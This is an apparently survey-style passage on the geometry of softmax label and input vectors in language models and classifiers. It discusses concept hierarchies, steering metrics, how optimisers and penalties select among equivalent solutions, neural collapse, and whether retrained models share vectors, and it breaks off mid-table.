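### Concept hierarchies and nonsense categories

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, because "not an animal" isn't a value in the sense that "female" is. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a length as well as a direction. The paper tests the extension on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into hierarchies.

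Their method first whitens the label vectors, then searches for a direction for each category along which the category's words have a high average and little spread. The theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal" and to the difference between "mammal" and "reptile". All animals should score equally along the "animal" direction, so moving from animals in general to mammals adds nothing along it. The theory also predicts that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron.

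*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same code to two sets of categories that shouldn't have this structure. One set consists of emotions, and the other of five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words from ChatGPT. In the post's plots, joy and sadness appear orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories show the same right angles and also form a simplex. The post attributes these results to high dimension, since random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. A commenter attributes them to the whitening, which he thinks may make most of the results trivial. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, later extended the criticism to the 2023 paper and reported that random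 data give similar results.

One of the criticised paper's authors replied under the post that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, the cosine between them was 0.2246. That is about ten times the typical size for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so the vectors aren't orthogonal, and since it is positive, they aren't opposites either. According to the critics, the authors argued by email that the theory doesn't require opposite directions, because some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely.

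The reply also reports that when the researchers paired categories with random parents, the cosines were no longer near zero, which is evidence against high dimension alone as the explanation. But the right angles remained when they shuffled the label vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "sandwich". The author attributes this to set inclusion, since every word in the child category is also in the parent category. When the researchers then estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

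The shuffled result occurs because a hundred vectors in general position in 2,048 dimensions always have some direction along which they all score the same, even if the words have nothing in common. A method that selects for little spread in the scores will find a direction close to this. The words in any subset of the hundred then score nearly the same, so the difference between child and parent has almost no component along the parent's direction. Words that weren't used to estimate the direction need not follow this pattern. Apparently, real animals still follow it in that case, but shuffled ones do not.

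The split therefore answers the objection to the right angles in hierarchies. The simplices still aren't evidence, because the vectors of any four categories form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. The author more or less accepts this in the reply, saying that the contribution is the definition of vectors with a length, and that the individual words should cluster at the corners, though in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

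### A metric that depends on the current prediction

Whitening uses one covariance matrix for the whole model and weights all labels equally. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, weight each label by its current probability instead. On a given input, let m be the average label vector under the model's prediction, and let H be the corresponding covariance matrix:

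$$m = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,g(y), \qquad H = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,(g(y)-m)(g(y)-m)^\top$$

The vector m and the matrix H are the first and second derivatives of the logarithm of the softmax denominator with respect to the input vector. H therefore measures how much a small change δ in the input vector alters the prediction. For the predictions before and after this change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is approximately ½δᵀHδ. A paired linear change turns H into AHAᵀ and δ into A⁻ᵀδ, so δᵀHδ stays the same. A shift changes m but not H.

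In the worked example, the input vector (1,2) gives label b a probability of 0.727 and label a a probability of 0.268. Moving the input vector a little in the direction (1,-1) changes the prediction, as measured by the divergence, about 18 times as much as an equally long move in the direction (1,1). The first move transfers probability between a and b, while the second mostly affects c, which has very little probability. At the input vector (0,0), where all labels are equally probable, a move in the direction (1,1) has three times the effect of one in the direction (1,-1). H equals S there, so the covariance matrix used in whitening and the causal inner product is the local metric for a model that gives every label the same probability, which language models rarely do.

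Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the approximation on 11 language models by making small changes to their internal vectors at several depths. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. He also compared ten independently trained models. For each, he computed the distances between its predictions on many pairs of texts, using the distance this metric defines, and then compared how the models ranked the pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.88, against 0.61 for distances between the models' last-layer vectors. Some disagreement between last-layer vectors is expected, because they can differ even between equivalent models. Picozzi's distances compare two texts, so they do not directly measure the similarity of two labels.

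#### Steering

Park and colleagues (2026) use the metric to steer models towards a concept. They start from a linear probe, a vector β whose dot product with the input vector predicts whether the output will express the concept. The usual method, which they call Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of β to the input vector. They object that a probe belongs to the space of label vectors, not the space of input vectors. In the worked example, the probe g(b) - g(a) is (-1,1) in the original model and (0,1) in the sheared one. Adding it to the input vector raises the log-odds of b against a from 1 to 3 in the original model but only to 2 in the sheared one, so the same procedure gives different probabilities in two equivalent models.

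Park and colleagues' alternative, dual steering, adds the multiple of β to the average label vector m and then finds the input vector that produces the new average. Because β and m change in the same way under a paired linear change, equivalent models go through the same sequence of predictions. Park and colleagues prove that, among all input vectors with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose prediction diverges least from the original. If the prediction splits cleanly into a part that involves the concept and a part that doesn't, dual steering also minimises the change in the unrelated part. When steering from male to female, for instance, probability should move from "father" to "mother", while the probability of "friend" should stay the same.

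In practice, the method takes small steps Δ that solve HΔ = εβ, where ε sets the step size. This fails when the model is confident. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, H contains no variation between male and female words, and the equation has no solution. Park and colleagues therefore add 0.005 times the identity matrix to H. The equation then has a solution, but the method is no longer exactly invariant, because the added term doesn't change with the coordinates as H does. Picozzi found that a regularising term that changed with the coordinates kept the steering direction the same to within 10⁻¹², while resetting the term to the identity matrix altered the direction considerably.

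The experiments compared Euclidean and dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B and a CLIP model, MetaCLIP-2. For Gemma, the researchers took contexts from 10,000 web texts, compiled more than 300 word pairs, and steered between verb forms and from English to French. Both methods made the target concept almost certain, but Euclidean steering tended to move probability to unrelated tokens on the way. In a sentence that ended "to build and", where the aim was to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains", it gave much of the probability to "to". On MetaCLIP-2, when the researchers steered from a cat to a dog, Euclidean steering temporarily ranked an image with both animals first, while dual steering went directly to images of dogs.

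Dual steering preserved the unrelated probabilities better on all three measures, though the size of its advantage depended on the probe. When the probe was the difference between the average input vectors of two groups of contexts, Euclidean steering often kept the total probability of the relevant word pairs steady and did little damage by the divergence measure, but it could still change the ranking of unrelated tokens.

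The theorem assumes that contexts with the same probe score always have the same probability of expressing the concept. The probes separated the two groups of test contexts, but they did not meet this assumption. Along the dual steering paths, the probability was typically lower than in ordinary contexts with the same score. A probe that fits natural text can therefore become unreliable once steering moves the input vector away from those that natural text produces, whichever metric is used to choose the path.

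## Analysis of training: which of the equivalent solutions is learned

Training produces one set of label vectors, although many others would give the same probabilities. Which set it produces depends on the starting values, the rule that updates the weights and any penalty added to the loss.

### The mean label vector under gradient descent

The usual loss for a softmax classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If t is the correct label for input x, the gradient for the vector of label y is

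$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g(y)} = \big(p(y\mid x) - \mathbf{1}[y=t]\big)\, f(x)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. A step therefore moves the correct label's vector towards f(x) and every other label's vector away from it, in proportion to that label's probability. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the indicators, so the gradients sum to zero over the labels.

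Suppose a is the correct label in the worked example, where the input vector is (1,2). A gradient step with learning rate η moves the vector of a by 0.732η(1,2), that of b by -0.727η(1,2) and that of c by -0.005η(1,2). These moves sum to zero, so the mean label vector does not change. It also stays fixed when training uses batches of inputs or momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step, because each gradient sums to zero over the labels.

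*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives this from symmetry. A shift doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along a shift. The paper proves a general theorem, similar to Noether's theorem in physics, that a symmetry of the loss gives a quantity that training conserves. Most of these conservation laws hold exactly only for infinitely small steps, but the one for shifts also holds for steps of ordinary size because the loss has no curvature in that direction.

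The mean of the label vectors therefore keeps its random starting value. The mean of k independent random vectors is about 1/√k times as long as a typical vector, or 0.4% of its length for 50,000 tokens and 32% for ten classes. So an image classifier with few classes can keep a noticeable random shift, although the shift matters less as the label vectors get longer.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The gradients don't change the mean label vector, so it shrinks exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the data. Kunin and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, by summing the final layer's weights over all classes for each input coordinate. The sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean halves about every 1,400 steps if the decay strength is 0.005, and about every 69,000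 steps if it is 0.0001.

A penalty on the squared lengths of the label vectors has the same effect. If ḡ is the mean label vector, then shifting all k vectors by v gives

$$\sum_y \|g(y)+v\|^2 = \sum_y \|g(y)-\bar g\|^2 + k\,\|\bar g+v\|^2$$

The total is smallest when v = -ḡ, so this penalty selects the centred vectors, which also satisfy the statisticians' sum-to-zero convention.

### Adam

Most developers of language models use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. This gives labels different step sizes, so their updates no longer cancel. On Adam's first step, each coordinate moves up or down by η, whatever the size of its gradient. In the worked example, the vector of a moves by (η,η) and those of b and c each move by (-η,-η), so the mean moves by (-η/3,-η/3).

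*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) found that Adam's running average of squared gradients for a token is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so a token that is 10,000 times rarer than another has its gradients scaled up about 100 times as much. A rare token is nearly always a wrong answer, so most of its updates push it away from the current input vector. In the mean of the label vectors, the correct label's movement exactly cancels this repulsion unless the optimiser rescales the two differently. Earlier work had attributed the drift of the mean to the repulsion alone.

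Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's running average with the mean over the vocabulary. They trained matching pairs of models and compared the cosines between word vectors with human similarity ratings from four standard lists of word pairs.

| Model size and training tokens | Optimiser | Test loss | Length of mean relative to average vector | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
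| 125 million, 20 billion | Adam | 3.03 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 125 million, 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | Adam | 2.278 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.277 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Adam | 2.131 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.129 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The larger models predict text about equally well with either optimiser, but their cosines agree with human judgements to different degrees. Equal losses don't make two models equivalent, and the researchers trained each larger model only once. They also don't report the correlations after centring the vectors from ordinary Adam, which would show how much of the difference comes from the shift.

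#### Shared token vectors

These models are tied, so each token's vector also receives gradients from its role as an input, and those gradients need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this explains the drift that remains under Coupled Adam, but they didn't test it. When they updated the token vectors of the 125-million-parameter model by gradient descent with momentum, the length of the mean vector stayed at 1% to 2% of the average vector's length, which suggests that the effect is slight in a model of that size.

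### Centring the label vectors during training

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, center the label vectors by subtracting their mean from each one after every training step. In an untied model, this changes neither the loss nor any gradient, so in exact arithmetic all the other weights train as they would without it. Two runs that differ only in this step would therefore produce equivalent models, but the cosines between label vectors could be very different in the two models.

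Computers round numbers, however, and a long shift makes the logits large. Suppose one label has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have 128. The first label's probability is 0.142, but it becomes 0.091 if the computer rounds that label's logit to 128. Such errors can make training diverge.

The experiments covered models from 16 to 221 million parameters, tied and untied, at seven learning rates. Centring prevented divergence about as well as capping the logits, and ordinary weight decay helped only a little. At high learning rates, Adam moved the mean far from zero even with weight decay, so the exponential shrinkage that Kunin and colleagues observed does not apply here.

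A common alternative, z-loss, penalises the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. Adding v to every label vector changes that logarithm by f(x)·v, so z-loss also favours some shifts over others, but it does not favour the one that centres the vectors. If all 50,304 tokens have the same logit, for example, the penalty is zero when that logit is about -10.8. The models trained with z-loss did have negative average logits.

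The tied models have no learned position vectors to compensate for the shift, so the equivalence is not exact, but Stollenwerk and colleagues found much the same pattern of stability.

### Penalising a product or its factors

Paired linear changes are harder to analyse, because they affect both sides of the dot product. Steck and colleagues study a simpler model that they can solve exactly. It recommends items to users from a matrix X, which has a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA are the user vectors. They compare two training objectives:

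$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\|AB^\top\|^2$$

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)$$

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product. Multiplying A by any invertible diagonal matrix D and B by D's inverse leaves that product unchanged, and therefore the predictions and the penalty, but it rescales the coordinates of the item vectors. If there are as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Other choices give other cosines, and the objective has the same value for all of them.

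Penalising the factors separately removes this freedom. If two positive numbers must have a product of 6, the sum of their squares is 37 for 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and smallest, at 12, when both equal √6. In the same way, the second objective divides the strength of each direction equally between the user vectors and the item vectors. Only rotations and reflections remain free, and these preserve cosines.

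The first penalty is equivalent to randomly dropping inputs during training, and the second resembles weight decay. Engineers usually choose between such methods based on accuracy, so their choice may unintentionally determine whether the cosines are arbitrary.

The paper simulates 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and its model has 50 dimensions. Under the first objective, three plausible choices of D gave very different tables of item cosines, and the second objective gave another. Steck and colleagues judge the differences from plots, without a numerical score. They also leave open whether the unique solution of the second objective gives the most meaningful similarities.

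*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* shows that a similar ambiguity affects test scores. It rescales each of the 300 coordinates of vectors from word2vec and GloVe, two older methods for learning word vectors. This leaves the training objective unchanged if the context vectors are rescaled to match. On a list of 353 word pairs, the rank correlation between cosines and human judgements rose from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe and from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec. On a list of 999 pairs, it rose from 0.371 to 0.560 for GloVe and from 0.441 to 0.583 for word2vec.

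These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same word pairs to choose the 300 scales and to score the results. They acknowledge that practical use would need separate test data. When they chose the scales at random for GloVe, the scores varied widely, and the original vectors did better than most of the rescaled ones. So the solution that training found was not typical of the equally good solutions.

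### From squared error to softmax

In Steck and colleagues' model, the dot product is the prediction, so adding the same vector to every item vector changes the fit. Softmax probabilities stay the same under both this shift and paired linear changes. A penalty on squared logits would remove the freedom to shift, because for each input the sum of the squared logits is smallest when they average zero. It would not restrict the paired linear changes, which preserve every logit.

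Now suppose the penalty applies equally to the squared lengths of the label vectors and the input vectors. Among equivalent models related by linear changes, the penalty is smallest when

$$\sum_y g(y)g(y)^\top = \sum_x f(x)f(x)^\top$$

so that both sides have the same size in every direction. This equation fixes the vectors up to rotations and reflections if both sets span the space. For the worked example, the table gives the resulting cosines for the two sets of four inputs introduced earlier. The inputs in the first set vary more along the first coordinate, and those in the second set vary more along the second.

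| Pair | Original cosine | Lowest penalty, first set | Lowest penalty, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| a and c | -0.71 | -0.76 | -0.44 |
| b and c | -0.71 | -0.44 | -0.76 |

The penalty gives the cosines definite values, but these depend on which inputs are in the training data. On both sets in this example, ranking the pairs by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by the variance of the log-odds.

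Weight decay in a real network penalises the weights that compute the input vectors, not the input vectors themselves. Kunin and colleagues describe a conservation law for units that are linear or replace negative values with zero. In the limit of very small steps, the sum of squares of the weights leading into such a unit, minus the sum of squares of those leading out, stays constant. Weight decay drives this difference towards zero, while steps of ordinary size add a term that depends on the gradients.

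Applied to the last layer, this law ties the size of each coordinate of the label vectors to the size of the weights that produce the matching coordinate of the input vectors. It determines how much to stretch each coordinate, but not the other linear changes. If the last step before the output layer is a plain matrix multiplication by W, and the rows of G are the label vectors, the same calculation shows that GᵀG - WWᵀ stays constant. Weight decay then leaves little freedom beyond rotations. The experiments confirmed the law on two convolutional layers, but not on an output layer. Adam breaks the law because it gives each weight its own step size.

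### Training with normalised vectors

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) is a reply to Steck and colleagues that attributes the problem to the training objective. Bouhsine concedes that their result is correct for vectors trained by dot products, and that normalising such vectors afterwards doesn't help. But he argues that the ambiguity never arises if training forces every item vector to have length 1, because a diagonal rescaling would break that constraint.

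His proof has a gap because it assumes that a rescaling can preserve a vector's length only if the vector is zero along every rescaled axis. Stretching one axis can compensate for shrinking another. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of the item vectors (1,1)/√2 and (-1,1)/√2 by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to -0.5. Such exceptions soon disappear with more items. In d dimensions, d items rule out any such rescaling by positive factors if their lists of squared coordinates are linearly independent.

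This argument does not cover every way softmax label vectors can change without affecting the probabilities. As shown earlier, even a typical language model's vocabulary is too small for the length constraint to rule out every combination of a linear change and a shift. The argument is stronger for classifiers that also normalise the input vectors, such as CLIP.

Even then, a definite cosine may not mean what people take it to mean, as the earlier example with six label vectors of length 1 showed. Bouhsine advises computing distances only in the geometry that the training objective used. That is sensible for new models but doesn't help with language models trained without such a constraint.

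### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse in 2020, in image classifiers trained well beyond the point where they make no errors on the training data. The input vectors of each class converge to a single point, and each label vector comes to point in the same direction as its class. The label vectors all have the same length, and the cosine between any two of them is

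$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

As shown earlier, this is the lowest possible average over all pairs. Here every pair reaches it. The arrangement needs at least k-1 dimensions.

Theorists explain the pattern by treating the input vectors as free variables that training can place anywhere. If the classes are also equally common, the loss and the penalty treat them all alike, and equal angles separate them as far as possible. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, note that under these assumptions, with cross-entropy and regularisation, the mean input vector is also zero. They therefore adapt image classifiers to corrupted images by centring the input vectors at the origin. On one type of noise, this aligned the directions of the vectors with those of the clean images almost as well as correcting for the true shift in the mean did.

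The cosines in a collapsed classifier are therefore well defined, but like the whitened cosines of a ten-class classifier, they contain no information about which classes are alike. The probabilities on the training images don't contain this information either, because all the wrong classes get the same probability. With ten classes, label vectors of length 1 and input vectors of length 5, the correct class gets a probability of 0.966 and each of the nine wrong classes gets 0.004. Any similarity the network has learned would have to appear on other images, whose input vectors need not lie at the ten points.

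Neural collapse is a limit, and large classifiers often don't meet its conditions. In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) examined networks trained on ImageNet-21K, an image collection with 21,841 classes, far more than the networks have dimensions. They took the label vectors of 1,000 classes from one network and checked whether each class had the same nearest neighbours as its name did in CLIP's text encoder. The label vectors agreed with the text better than averages of up to 50 image vectors per class did, whereas label vectors at equal angles would have had no meaningful nearest neighbours.

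Replacing the usual logit with the cosine between the input vector and the label vector lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points across five networks, from a little over 80%. This means that training had roughly aligned the input vectors with the label vectors, which the probabilities do not require. A paired linear change to both sets of vectors would leave the ordinary classifier's accuracy the same but could greatly reduce the cosine version's accuracy.

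### Rare labels and large vocabularies

When some classes are much rarer than others, the symmetry behind neural collapse disappears. A short calculation shows what a penalty does to rare labels in a model without biases. Let the penalty be λ/2 times the squared length of each label vector, let πₐ and π_b be the shares of training examples with labels a and b, and let no input vector be longer than R. At a minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. Averaging over the training examples gives

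$$\lambda\,(g(a)-g(b)) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_a-\mathbf{1}_b)\,f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(p(a\mid x)-p(b\mid x))\,f(x)\big]$$

Now take the dot product of both sides with g(a) - g(b). The last term becomes the average of the difference between the two probabilities times the logarithm of their ratio. These always have the same sign, so subtracting their product can only lower the right-hand side. What remains gives the bound

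$$\|g(a)-g(b)\| \le \frac{(\pi_a+\pi_b)\,R}{\lambda}$$

If each label makes up one example in a million, with R = 10 and λ = 0.0001, the two vectors are at most 0.2 apart, even if the labels have nothing in common. Whether their cosine is also high depends on how far both vectors are from the origin.

The bound assumes that training reaches a minimum of the penalised loss, but Adam with ordinary weight decay generally converges to a different point. The choice of optimiser can also reverse the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 105 billion tokens, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found a correlation of -0.52 with Adam and 0.71 with Coupled Adam.

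A large vocabulary also rules out equal angles, because k vectors with pairwise cosines of -1/(k-1) need k-1 dimensions. For 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, the root mean square of the cosines must be at least 0.036. This bound is too small to force any particular pair of tokens together, so the training data can influence which pairs end up close.

### Word co-occurrence

Consider a model that predicts a word from a single context word x. If it fits the data perfectly, its log-odds are

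$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = \mathrm{PMI}(x,a)-\mathrm{PMI}(x,b)+\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Here P is a word's overall frequency, and PMI, the pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Words that occur in the same contexts therefore have similar log-odds patterns. The cosines also depend on how training divides the log-odds between the input vectors and the label vectors.

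Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out which solution word-embedding models such as word2vec learn. These models learn the strongest eigenvectors of a matrix close to the PMI matrix, each multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. If how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The two strongest place the months on a circle, and the weaker ones add ripples to it. With the circle alone, the cosine would be 0.87 between January and February and -1 between January and July.

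The predicted shapes closely match those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model. The months still form a circle in word-embedding models with a moderate number of dimensions even after the researchers delete every sentence that mentions two months. They think this happens because the use of many other words varies with the season, and those words still reveal the order of the months.

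This is good evidence that the data can give learned vectors a meaningful shape. It is less direct evidence about the label vectors of a language model, because a language model predicts from the whole preceding text and may divide the eigenvalues differently. The square root in the word-embedding result corresponds to an equal division, as in Steck and colleagues' second objective. In a softmax model, tripling one axis of the months' circle and dividing the matching input coordinate by 3 would leave every probability the same. The months would then lie in order around an ellipse, but the cosine would be 0.98 between January and February and 0.5 between April and May.

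## Retraining experiments: how similar the vectors of similarly behaving models are

The identifiability theorems apply to models with exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models almost never have. To measure how similar such models are, researchers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and compare the vectors. This shows which solutions training reaches with a given network, dataset and optimiser, but not which solutions exist. Even if a hundred runs produced identical label vectors, adding the same vector to every label vector would still give a model with the same probabilities but different cosines. If two runs produce different vectors, the reason may be that the models make different predictions.

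### Canonical correlation analysis

Researchers usually test whether two sets of vectors are linearly related with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936. Given both models' vectors for the same inputs, CCA finds a direction u in the first model's space and a direction v in the second's that maximize the correlation between u·f(x) and v·f′(x) across inputs. It then finds more pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has d pairs. The mean CCA is the average of the d correlations. It is 1 if an invertible linear map followed by a shift turns one set of vectors into the other, and 0 if no direction in one space correlates with any direction in the other.

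In practice, one whitens both sets of vectors and computes the matrix of covariances between them. The singular values of that matrix are the canonical correlations.

Suppose the inputs come from four equally common classes, and the second model places classes c and d the other way round:

| Class | First model | Second model | Scores along (1,1) | Scores along (1,-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
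| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | -1 and -1 |
| c | (-1, 0) | (0, -1) | -1 and -1 | -1 and 1 |
| d | (0, -1) | (-1, 0) | -1 and -1 | 1 and -1 |

Along (1,1), the two models' scores match for every class, so the correlation is 1. Along (1,-1), their scores match for a and b but are opposite for c and d, so the correlation is 0. The mean CCA is therefore 0.5.

Multiplying either set of vectors by an invertible matrix doesn't change the mean CCA. Under the diversity condition, equivalent models therefore always score 1, even if the cosine between two labels is 0 in one model and 0.96 in the other. A high score is evidence that two models share what the probabilities determine, but not that their cosines agree. It also doesn't guarantee equal probabilities, because rotating only the label vectors can change the probabilities while the mean CCA stays at 1 for both the label vectors and the input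 vectors.

CCA also needs many more vectors than dimensions. With 64 dimensions and only 65 inputs, every correlation is 1 for any two sets of vectors in general position. For the same reason, the label vectors of two ten-class classifiers in nine dimensions always have a mean CCA of 1 if, within each classifier, the nine differences between one label vector and the others are linearly independent.

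Roeder and colleagues mention a related problem, that noisy dimensions with little variation can produce high correlations by chance. A common remedy, SVCCA, applies CCA only to the directions in which each model's vectors vary most. This loses some of CCA's invariance, because a paired linear change can stretch a direction of little variation enough that SVCCA keeps it.

### The controlled runs of 2020

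Roeder and colleagues first tested their theorem where its assumptions hold by design. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, divided them into 18 classes by angle, and added 20 input coordinates of noise. They trained a network with two-dimensional input vectors on these classes and used it to label the data. Then they trained two new networks from different random weights, both with the same architecture as the labeling network, so that they could in principle reproduce it exactly.

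The mean CCA between the two networks' input vectors rose during training. After about 4,000 iterations, a linear map aligned the two sets of vectors, apart from the error left by imperfect training. The researchers found a similar result when they twice trained a word-prediction model with two-dimensional vectors on about a billion words.

Their next experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and a harder task. The model received a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to find the patch from the bottom half of the same photograph among patches from other photographs. The candidate patches took the place of labels, so a second network computed their vectors. Both networks had three layers of 256 units and produced 64-dimensional vectors.

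The similarity between separately trained models increased during training. It also increased with the amount of training data and with network width, which the researchers varied from 64 to 8,192 units. The comparisons of data size and width each used five pairs of models.

The theorem gives reason to expect these trends if more data and larger networks bring both models closer to the same best set of probabilities. However, the experiment didn't measure how close the two models' probabilities were, so it can't rule out that large networks reach similar solutions for some other reason.

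### Nearly equal probabilities with unrelated vectors

One might hope that if two models' probabilities are nearly equal, their vectors are nearly related by a linear map. Whether this is true depends on what "nearly equal" means. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

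The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are equal. Training with cross-entropy amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the true label distribution to the model's, because the two quantities differ only by a constant.

The KL divergence weights each term by the label's probability, so very improbable labels hardly count. Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.999, 0.000999 and 0.000001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.007, but the log-odds between those two labels are 6.9 in one model and -6.9 in the other. The proof of identifiability uses log-odds, including those between two very unlikely labels.

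Nielsen and colleagues (2025) use this weakness to prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map relates their input vectors. Their construction works as follows:

1. Give all label vectors in the first model the same length ρ, and give every input vector a direction closest to the vector of its correct label.
2. To build the second model, permute some of the label vectors. Move the input vectors of those labels along with them, so that each keeps its length and its angle to its own label vector.
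3. Increase ρ in both models and leave the input vectors unchanged.

As ρ grows, the probability of the correct label approaches 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. But no linear map takes the first model's input vectors to the second's, because the vectors of some classes are rotated and those of others are not.

The four classes in the table above give a small example if each label vector is ρ times its class's vector. At ρ = 3, the correct label has a probability of 0.907 in both models, and the KL divergence between them is 0.129. At ρ = 12, the divergence is about 0.00007. The mean CCA stays at 0.5. On inputs of class a, the log-odds of c against d are -ρ in the first model and ρ in the second, so the difference in log-odds grows as the KL divergence falls.

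Nielsen and colleagues carried out the construction in two dimensions, with the label vectors evenly spaced around a circle:

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA of input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The mean CCA can be this low because some permutations remove all linear correlation between the class positions. For example, if five labels are evenly spaced around a circle in the order a, b, c, d, e, rearranging them in the order a, c, e, b, d makes both canonical correlations zero.

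As a corollary, if every input in the dataset has only one correct label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero even though no linear map relates their input vectors. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the identifiability theorem holds even approximately.

### Retraining on CIFAR-10

The construction proves that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them by training ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Each classifier used ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, to compute two-dimensional input vectors, and a small second network to compute the label vectors.

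In every model the input vectors formed one cluster per class, but the order of the clusters varied. In all ten models, "cat" was next to "dog" and "automobile" was next to "truck". "Airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in five models. In four others "frog" was between them, and in the remaining one the order differed even more. The researchers suggest that images of some classes are so alike that separating those classes would hurt performance, while the other classes fit equally well in several places.

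Two of the models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA of their input vectors was only 0.55. The label vector for "truck" was between those for "automobile" and "ship" in one model, and between those for "automobile" and "horse" in the other.

Nielsen and colleagues say that this mirrors their construction. The mechanism does look the same, but the two models are not close in KL divergence, which was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, higher than in any row of the table above. A divergence of 1.13 means that, for labels drawn from one model's predictions, the other model's probabilities are lower by a factor of about 3 in geometric mean. So the experiment shows that similar accuracy and loss don't imply similar vectors. It doesn't show that training can produce nearly equal probabilities and unrelated vectors.

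Using two-dimensional vectors also makes the result more likely. In a plane, the classes have to be arranged around a circle, and a linear map generally can't turn one order into another. In nine dimensions, a linear map and a shift can undo any rearrangement of ten clusters, so only differences in how the images vary within each class could lower the mean CCA. Ordinary classifiers have far more than two dimensions, so their runs may well agree better than these did.

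### Wider networks

Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether wider networks agree more. They used 20,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and each class consisted of a slice of the plane together with the opposite slice. For 4, 6, 10 and 18 classes, they trained networks of three layers with 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units per layer, using 20 random seeds for each combination. They kept only models with more than 90% accuracy:

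| Classes | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | fewer than 5 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
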